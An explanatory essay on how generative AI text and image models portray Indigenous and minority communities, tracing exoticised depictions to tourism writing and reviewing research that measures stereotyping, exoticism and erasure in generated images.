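# AI portrayals of Indigenous and minority communities for outside audiences

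## What a generated portrayal is and how it can harm the people portrayed

A portrayal of a community is a text, picture or video that describes or shows the community to an audience. Generative AI models, which produce new text or images on request, now make such portrayals routinely. People use them to learn about a religious holiday in a country they have never visited, to describe a mountain village for a travel company, or to create a picture of an Indigenous family at dinner for a magazine. Research concentrates on portrayals of Indigenous peoples, ethnic and religious minorities, and people in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Researchers ask how accurate these portrayals are and, as a separate question, whether they harm the people portrayed.

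### Three parties, one of them absent

Three parties have a stake in a portrayal: the community it shows, the person or firm that requests or publishes it, and the outsider, a reader or viewer who lacks the lived or scholarly knowledge to check it. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the requester and the outsider are the same person.

The community being described usually takes no part in the exchange between the user and the model. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the term "indirect stakeholders" for people affected by a system they never use. Their example is a patient whose doctor takes notes with a language model. That patient can ask the doctor what the notes contain, but a village described in a chat on another continent has no way of learning that the description exists. *Measuring Representational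 Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) similarly distinguishes the people in a picture from the people who read its automatic caption.

Users usually correct a chatbot by noticing a mistake and complaining or asking again, but someone who asks what a people is like generally doesn't know enough to notice one. A publisher may have an editor, but the editor often knows no more than the writer. A member of the community might spot the mistake in seconds, but typically sees the text only after publication, if at all. Even members can miss mistakes, since a twenty-year-old may know little about the history of a ceremony, and members disagree with one another. Community members may well have contributed to the model's training data. Ziems and colleagues note that developers train models on web data from people who never consented and often don't know their data was used.

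### How the models produce a portrayal

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word. In pre-training, the first stage, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. To write, the system picks a next word using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. It doesn't look anything up unless a developer has attached a search tool. In a made-up example, 60 of 100 training passages about a community mention dancing next and 40 mention schools. A system that always picked the more likely word would mention dancing every time, while one that picked in proportion to the probabilities would mention it 60 times in 100. Real systems often fall between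 the two, so they tend to repeat the common depiction even more often than it appears in the training text. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, see this pull towards the most likely continuation as one source of flattened cultural portrayals.

Most text-to-image models, which make pictures from a written prompt, work by removing noise. In training, developers add random speckle to captioned pictures and adjust the model's weights until it can estimate what to remove. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure speckle and removes it in steps, with the prompt steering each step towards pictures that had similar captions. A prompt such as "a village family at dinner" doesn't specify the clothes, the crockery or the roof. A written description can omit the roof, but a picture of the house has to show one. The model fills in such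 details with whatever usually accompanied similar words in training. If most of the pictures captioned with a people's name show its festivals, the model is likely to show that people in festival dress even at dinner.

After pre-training, developers usually train a model further on human ratings. Raters compare two outputs and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each output a score *r*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so if A scores one point higher, raters should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time. Finally, developers adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher.

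Whatever raters like or fail to notice thus ends up in the output. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where the public compares images from competing models. They found that the votes capture overall looks well but carry little information about less common problems, such as a requested object being left out. When they trained an image model on preference scores alone, the scores kept rising while the pictures first stopped improving and then got worse. To fix this, they added checklists that another model writes from the prompt, and one image model gained 69 points on Arena's leaderboard. Such checklists catch a missing object that the prompt asked for, but they would probably miss a wrong headdress that the prompt never mentioned.

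Other studies show that models can also pick up other biases from people's votes. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that reward models trained on human preferences favour attractive faces, and *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that optimising pictures for two widely used reward models turned diverse subjects into White ones. For text, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work that attributes the sameness of chatbot prose partly to raters' preference for familiar text. Outsiders might well also prefer the festival costume to the raincoat, but testing that would require insiders and outsiders to vote on the same pairs of pictures.

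Merging the ratings may also hide distinct local viewpoints. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark chatbot answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79 per cent of prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, but training towards a single winner would have kept only one. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957 for Malaya or 1963 for the federation that also included Sabah and Sarawak. The 79 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers, and random choices at that rate would have produced the same pattern for about 80 per cent of prompts. The case for distinct local viewpoints therefore rests on the written reasons participants gave.

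### One village, described twice

Ilvara is an invented village of about 900 people on the bend of a river. The fishers go out at dawn, as their grandparents did, and sell their catch through a cooperative that sends the day's prices to their phones. Many families weave mats from river reeds and sell them at the market and online. Children learn the local and the national language at the village school. Most roofs are metal and a few are thatch. A third of the adults work in the district town, a bus ride away. Every August the village holds a festival on the riverbank, where people sing songs whose age nobody knows.

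A travel writer, or a model, might turn these facts into this:

> Ilvara is a river village of about 900 people. A third of the adults work in the district town, a bus ride away. The fishers go out at dawn and get the cooperative's prices on their phones. Children study in two languages at the village school. Many families weave reed mats, which you can buy at the market or online. The river festival is in August.

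Or into this:

> Ilvara lies on a bend of the river, where fishers still set out at dawn as their grandparents did. Families weave mats from river reeds. The roofs are thatched, and children learn the village language. Every August the people gather on the riverbank for songs so old that nobody can say when they began.

No sentence in the second text is false, but a reader could easily conclude that Ilvara has no phones, commuters or metal roofs. The word "still" makes starting at dawn sound like an old custom, when it may just be a good time to catch fish. "There are roofs of thatch" is true of a few houses but reads as a description of the whole village. The text also leaves out the school and mentions only half of what it teaches.

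The first text is selective too, since it leaves out the thatch and the age of the songs. A villager for whom the festival is the centre of the year might find it a poor account of the place. Any short text has to leave facts out, and readers take from its framing (the choice and order of facts) an idea of what the community essentially is. A fact-checker with the list would pass both texts. For the same reason, a model that answers every factual question about Ilvara correctly might still write the second text by default, so researchers have to test framing separately from knowledge.

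### Kinds of harm

Representational harm is harm to a group's social standing and to how others see it. Engelmann and Susser contrast it with distributive harm, such as losing a job or a loan because of an automated decision. Researchers divide representational harm into several overlapping kinds.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, give unusually exact definitions, using a distinction from the philosophy of language between the act performed in saying something and the effects of saying it. "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and someone passing the salt is an effect of it. A stereotype is ordinarily understood as a fixed, over-general belief about a group. Under the paper's definition, an output stereotypes when it treats members of a group as alike, and as different from others, in some trait, even a flattering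 one, that also serves as a mark of genuine membership. For example, "Ilvarans are born fishers" implies that an Ilvaran who works as an accountant is somewhat less Ilvaran.

Demeaning content lowers a group by setting it apart, but doesn't treat a trait as a requirement for belonging to it. It includes insults and comparisons with children or animals. It also includes glorification, because praising a people as "so brave in the face of so much adversity" reduces them to one admirable quality. Corvi and colleagues also mention glorification under stereotyping, so their scheme doesn't fully separate the two categories.

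Exoticism means overemphasizing certain features of a culture and losing accurate detail as a result. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from an ordinary stereotype because it persists even when the request calls for something else. For example, an article requested about the Ilvara cooperative's price messages still includes the thatch and the ancient songs. Ghosh and colleagues measured the same pattern in generated images, where Indigenous Americans kept their feathered headgear even when the prompt specified caps.

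*Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of erasure. In erasure by omission, a culture does not appear at all, as when Ilvara is missing from every list of river villages worth a visit. In erasure by simplification, as in the second Ilvara text, the culture appears with only one dimension, which the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie calls a "single story".

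One output can fit several of these descriptions. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected failures of image models from participants in the Global South. One participant, from Karnataka in southern India, noted that a prompt for an Indian bride yielded only North Indian ceremonies. The paper classifies this as stereotyping, but it is also simplification if the community considered is India, and omission if it is Karnataka.

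### What a claim of erasure has to specify

Researchers have used "erasure" more loosely than the other terms. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (natural language processing, the computing field that language models come from), reviewed nine papers that define or measure it. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021), for example, defines erasure as a lack of "adequate representation" of a social group, without specifying what would be adequate. Schwöbel and colleagues (2023) measured how likely a model is to complete "I am from" with a given country's name, and compared that with the country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why population should be the standard, and whether the measure concerns countries or the English speakers in them. Above all, the papers seldom state what a better output would look like. Liu and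 colleagues had to infer what Qadri and colleagues would consider better, perhaps equal amounts of cultural information about every place.

Their own definition has six parts, which the Ilvara example can fill in.

| Part | What the analyst must specify | The second Ilvara text |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what goes missing | Wage work, schooling and trade |
| Object of analysis | Where to look for the erasure | The travel text |
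| Background conditions | Social or historical patterns not worth repeating | Writing that places such villages in the past |
| Base knowledge | What the output ought to reflect | The full list of facts |
| Alternative | An output that repeats the pattern less | The first text |
| De-emphasis | How the output plays the target down by comparison | Silence about phones and buses; the word "still" |

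Erasure, then, is playing down the target, compared with an alternative that draws on the same knowledge and does less to repeat the unwanted pattern. This definition excludes some complaints. If the publisher had asked only for a paragraph about the festival songs, nobody could reasonably expect it to mention the bus. The definition can also be used to find erasure in a single text, whereas most of the nine papers look for a pattern across many. But it doesn't specify which alternative to use. A villager who thinks the first text makes home sound like a commuter suburb would write a third one, and might then find that both of the others erase something.

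### Whether a flattering picture harms anyone

There is serious reason to doubt that the second Ilvara text harms anyone. It is pleasant, it might bring visitors and sell mats, and it is something the villagers might have written themselves for a guesthouse website. A reader who comes away with a slightly wrong idea of the roofs will probably never vote on anything that concerns Ilvara or hire anyone from there.

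Engelmann and Susser partly agree, arguing that inaccuracy alone does not show injustice. They judge a portrayal by whether it undermines people's ability to take part in society as equals, a standard they take from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser. They argue that an accurate portrayal can also be unjust by this standard. Image searches that returned mostly male doctors and female nurses, for example, roughly matched the American workforce of the time but arguably still helped keep women's status lower.

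A definition can't establish harm either. Corvi and colleagues rightly separate outputs from their effects, but they count the entrenching of a social hierarchy as an effect that occurs the moment the system produces the output. A sceptic has no reason to accept that before seeing a change in somebody's beliefs or conduct. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* offers a better reply, which is that the damage from stereotyping and erasure appears mainly across many outputs. Ten thousand dreamy paragraphs about Ilvara may do harm when hardly anything else is in circulation, even if a single one would not.

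The most direct test of that reply would be an experiment on readers. Researchers would give outsiders one of the two Ilvara texts at random and ask, some weeks later, what they believe about the village, such as whether people there have phones or whether an engineer might come from there. They would also ask about the villagers' standing, for example whether the villagers or an outside agency should decide on a new road. Because the harm supposedly builds up, some readers should see dozens of such texts about different places, in the proportions that real models produce. A third group should read brochures by human writers, so that researchers can separate what AI adds from the existing effect of tourism writing.

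Showing harm requires evidence from the portrayed communities as well as evidence about readers' beliefs. It would need to cover whether visitors, employers or officials treat people differently, whether guides feel they must put their phones away, how much the extra visitors earn the village, and how its members weigh those earnings against any drawbacks. If this evidence showed no harm, and readers of the second text treated villagers just as other people did, the only remaining complaint would be the villagers' own objection to the picture, if they have one. That may be reason enough to rewrite the text, but it is a different complaint from saying that the text changes how villagers are treated.

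## How tourism came to portray communities as exotic

People wrote texts like the second description of Ilvara long before language models existed. Missionaries, colonial officials and novelists described distant places for readers who would never see them, and holiday brochure copywriters later reused many of the same images. Scholars of tourism have studied this material since the 1970s. They mostly agree on what it contains, but disagree about how much harm it does and how to view communities that sell the exotic picture themselves.

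### Images that reach the visitor first

The literary scholar Edward Said supplied much of the vocabulary for describing such portrayals in *Orientalism* (1978). He used the word for how Europeans, above all in Britain and France, had studied, described and governed "the Orient", by which he chiefly meant the Arab and Islamic world. Their writing divided humanity into a West that reasoned and progressed and an East that did neither, a division Said argued was useful to empires. An official who "knew" that Egyptians couldn't govern themselves had a reason to govern them, and his post gave him the authority to write about them. *The perennial Western tourism representations of India that refuse to die* (Bandyopadhyay, 2009) quotes Said's description of a one-sided exchange in which the Oriental is a source of information and only the Orientalist is a source of knowledge. One of Said's examples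 is Kuchuk Hanem, an Egyptian dancer and courtesan whom the novelist Gustave Flaubert met in 1850. European readers got their idea of her, and through her of "Oriental women", from Flaubert alone.

Said also described a "textual attitude", in which people trust a book about a place over their own confusing experience of it. Travellers who complain that a country wasn't what they expected often mean that it didn't match the guidebook. A reader who learns from a book that lions are fierce and then meets a fierce lion will trust the author's next book too. Said thought texts could in this way help create the reality they seemed to describe. His critics reply that he made Western writing look more uniform than it was and paid little attention to how the people it described responded.

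In *The Tourist Gaze* (1990), the sociologist John Urry argued that tourists look at places and people in a way they have learned from society, and that images and texts shape this gaze before they arrive. He drew on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who had described how doctors learn to look at a patient's body. Tourists learn what deserves attention, usually whatever differs from life at home, and read it as a sign of something larger. In Urry's example, tourists who see two people kissing in Paris see "timeless romantic Paris". They look for the scenes that brochures and television have already shown them, photograph them, and show the photographs at home as proof of the trip. Urry recognized that tastes differ by class and period, and that some tourists want to be alone with a landscape while others want a crowded promenade.

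Hosts soon learn what visitors want. Dean MacCannell, another sociologist, argued in his article *Staged Authenticity* (1973) and his book *The Tourist* (1976) that modern tourists want to see how other people really live. He borrowed Erving Goffman's distinction between a front region, where performers meet their audience, and a back region, where they prepare and relax. In a restaurant, these are the dining room and the kitchen. Because tourists want to see the back region, hosts have a reason to make a front region look like one. MacCannell called this staged authenticity.

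MacCannell described six steps from the "front" that a community presents to visitors to the "back" where its members live out of view. The first is a plain front, and the second is a front with a few touches of the back, such as a seafood restaurant with a fishing net on the wall. The third is a front that fully imitates a back. The fourth is a back that outsiders may enter, the fifth is a back that its occupants have tidied because visitors will glimpse it, and the sixth is the back itself. A family who cook for paying guests in their own kitchen are probably on the fifth step. Tourists can seldom tell which step they have reached, so someone who travels to see past the brochure's portrayal may mistake a staged scene for first-hand evidence that the portrayal is accurate.

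The travel trade has commercial reasons to keep portraying communities as exotic. Caton (2011), in *Pedagogy and the Other*, draws on earlier research to describe how companies first promote a destination with images that people already recognise, and then produce sites to match, so that visitors find what they expected.

### Three myths for three kinds of destination

Much of the evidence comes from brochures, which are easy to collect and which companies write to attract customers. Britton (1979), in *The Image of the Third World in Tourism Marketing*, argued that advertisers sold poor countries as unspoiled paradises and hid ordinary living conditions. Silver (1993), in *Marketing Authenticity in Third World Countries*, added that the "authentic" natives in travel literature tend to resemble what Westerners have long imagined.

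Echtner and Prasad (2003), in *The Context of Third World Tourism Marketing*, turned these observations into a classification. They coded the words and pictures in brochures for twelve countries, recording the attractions, the people who appear, what those people do, and the general atmosphere. They then interpreted the patterns through postcolonial theory, which studies how ideas from the colonial period outlast colonial rule. They found three myths, each associated mainly with one kind of destination.

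| Myth | Kind of destination | Countries | Typical brochure content | Implied contrast with the visitor's home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unchanged | "Oriental" | China, Egypt, India, Thailand, Turkey | Tombs, temples and palaces, with local people as part of the ancient scene | Home is modern and keeps changing |
| The unrestrained | Sea and sand | Cuba, Fiji, Jamaica | Beaches, plenty of everything, and smiling people who serve | Home is a place of work and rules |
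| The uncivilized | Frontier | Costa Rica, Ecuador, Kenya, Namibia | Wild animals and landscapes, with people absent or "tribal" | Home is orderly and civilized |

The myth in each row depends on the kind of holiday on sale, but it shapes how the whole country is portrayed. Kenya has beaches and Egypt has resorts on the Red Sea, so a company could sell either country under another myth. The choice of myth also affects how residents are portrayed. Marketing presents Thai villagers as remnants of the past and Jamaicans as waiters, and it may leave Costa Ricans out altogether.

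Marketing for beach destinations can also leave out the people who live there. In *Paradise Without People*, Echtner (2010) analysed brochures for Mauritius and found that they showed the island as mostly empty, although it has more than a million inhabitants. In the terms Qadri and colleagues use for language models, this is erasure by omission, whereas the myth of the unchanged is closer to erasure by simplification.

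This pattern could partly reflect how holidays are sold. Companies that sell trips to the pyramids will show the pyramids, and brochures for Rome are also full of ruins. Echtner and Prasad looked only at Third World countries, so their study can't show how far Egypt's treatment differs from Italy's. A better comparison would count how often present-day residents of Rome and Cairo appear with laptops, cars and office jobs. If such images were equally rare for both cities, selling holidays would explain much of the pattern, and colonial history would explain less of it.

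Some brochures also depart from the pattern of showing communities as unchanged. The anthropologist Tom Selwyn studied two sets of brochures for South-East Asia, one from travel agents in Camden Town, London, in 1990 and the other from a London trade fair in 1991. Several stressed how closely the traditional and the modern exist together, and linked this to closeness between ethnic groups. That picture is flattering and probably too neat. Sarmento and Brito-Henriques (2013), in *Tourism in the Global South*, mention that critics accuse postcolonial research itself of treating very different places as alike by grouping them all under "Third World".

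### India in 1888 and 2001

To test whether brochures inherited their images from colonial writing, Bandyopadhyay compared three nineteenth-century books about India with brochures and American newspaper and magazine articles from 1993 to 2003. Four themes appeared in both: timelessness, poverty, exotic women and effeminate men.

The evidence is strongest for the portrayal of communities as timeless. In *Bits about India* (1888), H. H. Holcomb described people left behind on a station platform who call it fate, light a hookah and wait for the next train. A 2003 brochure praised a town's narrow streets for their "almost medieval feel". A writer for *Condé Nast Traveler* (2001) was dejected by India's enthusiasm for new things and wanted the country to stay as it had been twenty years earlier, when it was cheaper and less like home. One modern example of how poverty is portrayed is a photograph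 of a Western woman on a bullock cart among poor children, captioned "your chariot awaits".

The rest of Bandyopadhyay's case is weaker. He gives quotations without counts, so they may be typical or merely the most striking. He calls the three older authors British, but his reference list gives publishers in Philadelphia, Columbus and Milwaukee, one of them a Presbyterian board. Writers for a church press may have had their own reasons to dwell on helplessness, such as raising money for missions. His modern evidence for "effeminate men" is bearded holy men, colourful clothes and humble jobs, which have little to do with effeminacy. One quotation, about the lasting appeal of snake charmers, comes from a 2002 news story headlined "India's Snake Charmers Fade, Blaming Eco-Laws, TV". That story reported a change, so it is weak evidence that India is portrayed as unchanging.

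Lucas (2013), in *Orientalism and Imperialism in French West Africa*, similarly argues that tourism writing about Mauritania's "Moorish" populations rested on Orientalist assumptions both during and after French rule.

Very few of these researchers asked readers what they took from the texts. Bandyopadhyay cites one exception, a 1958 book for which Harold Isaacs interviewed 181 Americans about China and India. Without any prompting, 69 of them (38 per cent) named Rudyard Kipling, who had died in 1936, as a source of their impressions of India. The finding shows that such writing can stay with readers for decades, but not that it changed how they treated Indians.

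### Peoples placed in the past

Tourism that offers visitors a view of Indigenous life is also political, since many Indigenous peoples still claim the land that the tourists have come to see. Virk (2024) bases the argument of *Settler Colonialism and Indigenous Tourism* on this point. In settler colonialism, colonists come to stay and take over the land, and Virk follows other theorists in treating it as a structure that still operates.

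Virk's argument starts with the "human zoos" of the nineteenth century, where exhibitors displayed Indigenous people in artificial villages. Writers and artists of the period, such as the painter George Catlin, presented the same peoples as primitive, and audiences learned to think of them as dying out. This made it easier to justify taking their land, since a people that belonged to the past would not need it. Virk thinks tourism still has this effect in a gentler form. He borrows the political theorist Kevin Bruyneel's idea that Indigenous people are everywhere as symbols but absent as political actors. He also borrows the term "settler bricolage" for the way settlers detach Indigenous objects and images from their meanings and reassemble them into a story that suits the settlers.

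The case study concerns the Seminole and the Miccosukee, two distinct nations in Florida. Three wars and the advance of settlers pushed both into the Everglades. Between the 1930s and the 1960s, the cities of South Florida grew towards them, and tourists began to arrive. Both nations sold crafts and staged alligator wrestling, which brought in money and helped them stay independent of the surrounding society. Virk visited the area in 2023 and photographed a shop at Gator Park, a settler-owned business that sells "authentic" Indigenous goods. Most of the goods were dream catchers and clay pots with no connection to either nation. Dream catchers come from the Ojibwe, who live around the Great Lakes.

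It is hard to tell who earns from this trade. Sarmento and Brito-Henriques recall that critics in the 1970s already complained that outside interests kept most of the benefits of tourism and left the costs to the destinations. Virk cites a Native tourism association's estimate that Indigenous tourism added $14 billion to the United States economy in 2021, and Airbnb's figure of more than $219 million for Indigenous communities there in 2022. Both numbers come from organisations with an interest in the trade, and neither measures how much a carver, guide or cook takes home. Nobody reports how much Gator Park makes from its dream catchers, though that figure would best support the charge of exploitation.

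Virk relies on other people's research and his own photographs, and he did not interview tourists or members of the two nations. This evidence is enough to show that some businesses sell a generic "Indian", but not to support his broader claim that settler society aims for Indigenous tourism without Indigenous people. He also says that settler society forced the Seminole to turn their culture into a product by offering them almost no economic support, but he leaves out gambling. The Seminole Tribe of Florida opened a high-stakes bingo hall in 1979 and bought the Hard Rock hotel and casino business in 2007. A nation with that income can choose how to present itself. Virk admires one result, the Ah-Tah-Thi-Ki Museum, where the Seminole portray themselves as a people with a present and a future as well as a past. He adds that he isn't criticising communities that take up tourism.

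### Selling a custom and keeping it

Much of this criticism assumes that commodification, or turning something into a product for sale, makes a ceremony lose its meaning once people perform it for paying strangers. The anthropologist Davydd Greenwood gave the classic example in *Culture by the Pound* (1977). The Basque town of Fuenterrabia holds a yearly parade, the Alarde, to celebrate its survival of a French siege in 1638. In 1969 the town council decided to hold it twice on the same day so that more visitors could watch. Within two years, Greenwood reported, people were avoiding a ritual they had once loved, and the council was considering paying them to take part.

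The sociologist Erik Cohen disputed the general rule in *Authenticity and Commoditization in Tourism* (1988). He argued that tourism often reaches a custom already in decline, because young people have left or factory goods have replaced the local craft. Outside buyers may then be the only reason anyone still learns the skill. He also argued that authenticity can change over time. Something people invented for visitors can, over a generation or two, become part of how they see themselves, which Cohen called "emergent authenticity". Performers may also find new meanings in a dance they perform for paying visitors, such as pride in showing it to foreigners.

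The later history of the Alarde fits Cohen's view fairly well. In 1989, Greenwood added that the parade had since taken on new political meaning as Basques fought for regional rights. Sarmento and Brito-Henriques cite a similar argument from South Africa by Marshall (2004), that ordinary people can experience even the sale of their heritage as empowering because it acknowledges their culture and history. Cohen showed that commodification can keep a practice alive, but he didn't estimate how often it does. Whether it has done so for a particular custom depends on what would have happened without tourists, which is hard to judge because researchers rarely have a comparable village that tourists didn't visit.

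Hosts also form their own views of visitors. Darya Maoz, in *The Mutual Gaze* (2006), studied Israeli backpackers in India and the Indians who worked with them. The Indians also had stereotypes, for example that Israelis were rude and easy to fool, and used them to decide how to treat their guests. Some cooperated, some resisted openly, and others resisted in ways their guests didn't notice. Many backpackers had little idea that their hosts were observing them. Hosts who know what visitors want to see can supply it, charge for it and laugh about it afterwards, so it is hard to see them as passive victims. They still have less power than the backpackers, because they usually can't leave for the next town as their guests can.

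Some communities go further and use the exotic image on purpose, sometimes for political ends rather than income. Researchers call this self-exoticization. In 1989 the Kayapó, an Indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon, led a protest at Altamira against planned dams on the Xingu River. They came in feathers and body paint, and some carried video cameras. The foreign press covered the protest enthusiastically, and the plans stalled for years. In *Body Paint, Feathers, and VCRs* (1997), the anthropologist Beth Conklin found that Indigenous activists had good reasons to dress as foreign supporters expected. But she also saw that Indigenous people who wear ordinary clothes and have no spectacular costume may look less genuine to the same supporters, although their claims to land are just as good.

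### When a community paints its own picture

Suppose two companies in Florida put on identical alligator-wrestling shows, one owned by an outsider and the other run by its Seminole performers. A tourist would leave either show with the same idea of Seminole life, so insider authorship does not by itself make a portrayal more accurate. An outside journalist who spends a month reporting on a land dispute might well inform people better than either show.

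The moral difference is mostly in who controls the show. Performers who run their own show can change it, keep parts of their life out of it, explain it to the audience, or close it. They also keep the profits and know what the show leaves out. An outside owner can make all these decisions without the performers and may not know when a costume is inaccurate.

Communities have varying degrees of control over how tourism portrays them. Virk cites the Hawaiian scholar Haunani-Kay Trask, who described a "hostage economy" in which a job in tourism means taking part in one's own degradation. That description is too strong for a nation with a large casino business, but it may be fair for a family whose only other choice is to leave home. One rough test is whether the performers could drop the exotic parts of the show and still make a living. If they couldn't, tourists' expectations determine much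 of what they perform, even when every performer and manager belongs to the community.

The word "community" can also hide disagreements among its members. A guesthouse owner in Ilvara may earn well from the thatch and the ancient songs, while her neighbour, an accountant, is tired of colleagues in town asking whether he has electricity. The owner can fairly decide how to advertise her guesthouse, but it is less clear that she can fairly decide how outsiders see her neighbour. Conklin's point about the Amazon illustrates the same problem on a larger scale, because one people's successful image can become the standard that others have to meet.

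Outsiders have good reason to respect a dance troupe's choice of costume, and it would be patronising to tell the dancers to perform in jeans. But a travel company that copies a photograph of the troupe to represent the everyday life of the whole people is using it in a way the dancers never agreed to. The performance was defensible because the dancers could explain it or withdraw it, and they can no longer do either with the picture.

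### What a model might learn from this material

None of these studies examined generative AI, but they suggest a hypothesis about it. If much of a model's training material about a place comes from people who sell trips there, the model would portray the place as the type of destination they sell, even when the request has nothing to do with travel. Requests about family breakfasts would then produce distorted portrayals, with old stone structures in Egypt, a beach in Fiji and "tribal" dress in Namibia. Photographs that communities staged for their own purposes would strengthen the effect, because they enter the training data without the performers' explanations.

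Developers collect more than brochures, and news reports, encyclopaedias and residents' own posts could weaken the influence of tourism material on the results. In 2009, Bandyopadhyay left open whether blogs, podcasts and online videos had replaced the old images of India. The hypothesis would gain support if the distortions were strongest for places that appear in the training data mainly through tourism, and weaker for places whose residents publish a lot about themselves. It would fail if the share of tourism material made no difference, or if all three breakfasts were portrayed as exotic in the same way.

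## How image generators make communities look exotic

Researchers have run tests much like the three breakfasts, in which they name a people and an ordinary activity, then check whether the picture shows the activity or a costume. They call the failure exoticism, a term they take from *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures* (2024). For that paper, Sourojit Ghosh and four co-authors held five focus groups with people from different Indian subcultures to discuss pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. Ghosh's team suspected that the problem went well beyond India, and a larger study tested that in 2025.

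### The same person at home, at work and on a hike

Ghosh and colleagues chose 13 countries that they group as the "Global South": India, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Ethiopia, Libya, Sudan, Tunisia, Colombia, Honduras, Mexico and Venezuela. They compared these with the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, because earlier work had found that models' default "person" most closely resembles people from those three countries. Their prompts paired a country with an activity, as in "Person from Libya getting groceries". Other activities included cooking, hiking, taking a flight, playing sports, and being at home or at work. According to the main text, they generated 25 Stable Diffusion images for each prompt and added examples from DALL-E 3, the image model then available in ChatGPT.

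They also generated baseline pictures for each country from a prompt with no activity, such as "Person from Libya". If the model takes the activity seriously, the shopper should look quite different from the baseline. To measure the difference, the researchers used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Similar pictures get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is

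cos(*a*, *b*) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|),

where |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*.

A made-up example with two numbers, one for costume and one for kitchen, shows how the score works. The baseline picture is (4, 0), all costume and no kitchen. A cooking picture that adds a kitchen but keeps the costume might be (4, 3), which gives 16 / (4 × 5) = 0.8. One that swaps most of the costume for an apron might be (1, 3), which gives 4 / (4 × 3.16), or about 0.32. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none with such a clear meaning, but the score is calculated the same way. A high score means that adding the activity barely changed the picture.

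The 13 countries averaged 0.74 and the other three averaged 0.40. The table lists some of the countries, with the activities that changed the picture most and least.

| Country | Average score | Activity that changed the picture most | Activity that changed it least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papua New Guinea | 0.88 | Sports (0.73) | At home (0.93) |
| Sudan | 0.81 | Sports (0.71) | Hiking (0.92) |
| Egypt | 0.73 | Sports (0.68) | At home (0.81) |
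| Honduras | 0.68 | Hiking (0.52) | At home (0.88) |
| Colombia | 0.63 | Flying (0.46) | Groceries (0.79) |
| Australia | 0.42 | Groceries (0.32) | Cooking (0.52) |
| United Kingdom | 0.42 | At home (0.38) | Cooking (0.44) |
| United States | 0.36 | At home (0.29) | At work (0.48) |

Colombia's average is the lowest of the 13 but still well above Australia's and the United Kingdom's. Individual activities overlap, though. A Colombian on a flight differs more from the baseline than an Australian cooking.

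In the pictures, Mexicans wear sombreros while they play soccer, hike and cook. Egyptians cook and fly in the nemes, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs. People from Papua New Guinea shop for groceries shirtless and in face paint. Sudanese people wear white robes and turbans for every activity. Many Sudanese do wear these, but not all of them and not for everything. Americans and Britons, by contrast, wear aprons in the kitchen, polo shirts on the golf course and office clothes at work. The nemes and the face paint would fit into the brochures that Echtner and Prasad sorted under the myths of the unchanged and the uncivilized.

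### Indigenous Americans in caps

A low score for the United States doesn't mean that the model portrays all Americans well. Ghosh and colleagues added the word "Indigenous" to prompts about Americans and Australians, and the pictures changed at once. Americans at work sat at desks with computers, while Indigenous people worked with sticks in what looked like the countryside. Australians socialised in a flat and Indigenous Australians on the ground outdoors. Americans "in Parliament" sat in an official chamber, and Indigenous Americans gathered around a fire. (The United States has a Congress, but the odd wording was the same for both groups.)

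The paper's most telling result is that Indigenous Americans still had feathers when the prompt asked for caps, while other Americans got baseball caps. Someone who names a country presumably wants to see some sign of it, and an Egyptian in jeans in a plain kitchen could be anywhere, so adding the nemes is a guess at what the user meant, but a request for a cap leaves nothing to guess. A count of how many of the 25 pictures showed feathers would make the result stronger, but for the Indigenous cases the researchers looked at the pictures and reported no scores.

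Ghosh and colleagues found similar differences within India. A Hindu surgeon wore a scrub cap in the operating theatre, while a Muslim surgeon wore a religious skullcap. A professor from the Brahmin caste taught in a classroom, while a Dalit professor, from the group the caste system places at the bottom, taught outdoors with students on the ground. People from the north-eastern states kept appearing in red. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that red may be common in the region's traditional dress.

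### What the similarity score leaves open

The scores do not control for how varied the baseline pictures are. Suppose the baseline Americans differ so much in age, skin colour and clothes that they score only 0.40 against one another. An average of 0.36 for the activity pictures would then mean that the activity changed almost nothing. The same would be true of a score of 0.88 for Papua New Guineans if their baseline pictures score 0.92 against one another. Measuring the activity's effect requires comparing the baseline pictures with each other first, then seeing how far the score falls when the prompt adds an activity. The aprons and polo shirts suggest that the activity did change the American pictures, but the gap between 0.74 and 0.40 probably reflects both how much the activity matters and how uniform the model makes a people look to begin with, which may be a separate fault.

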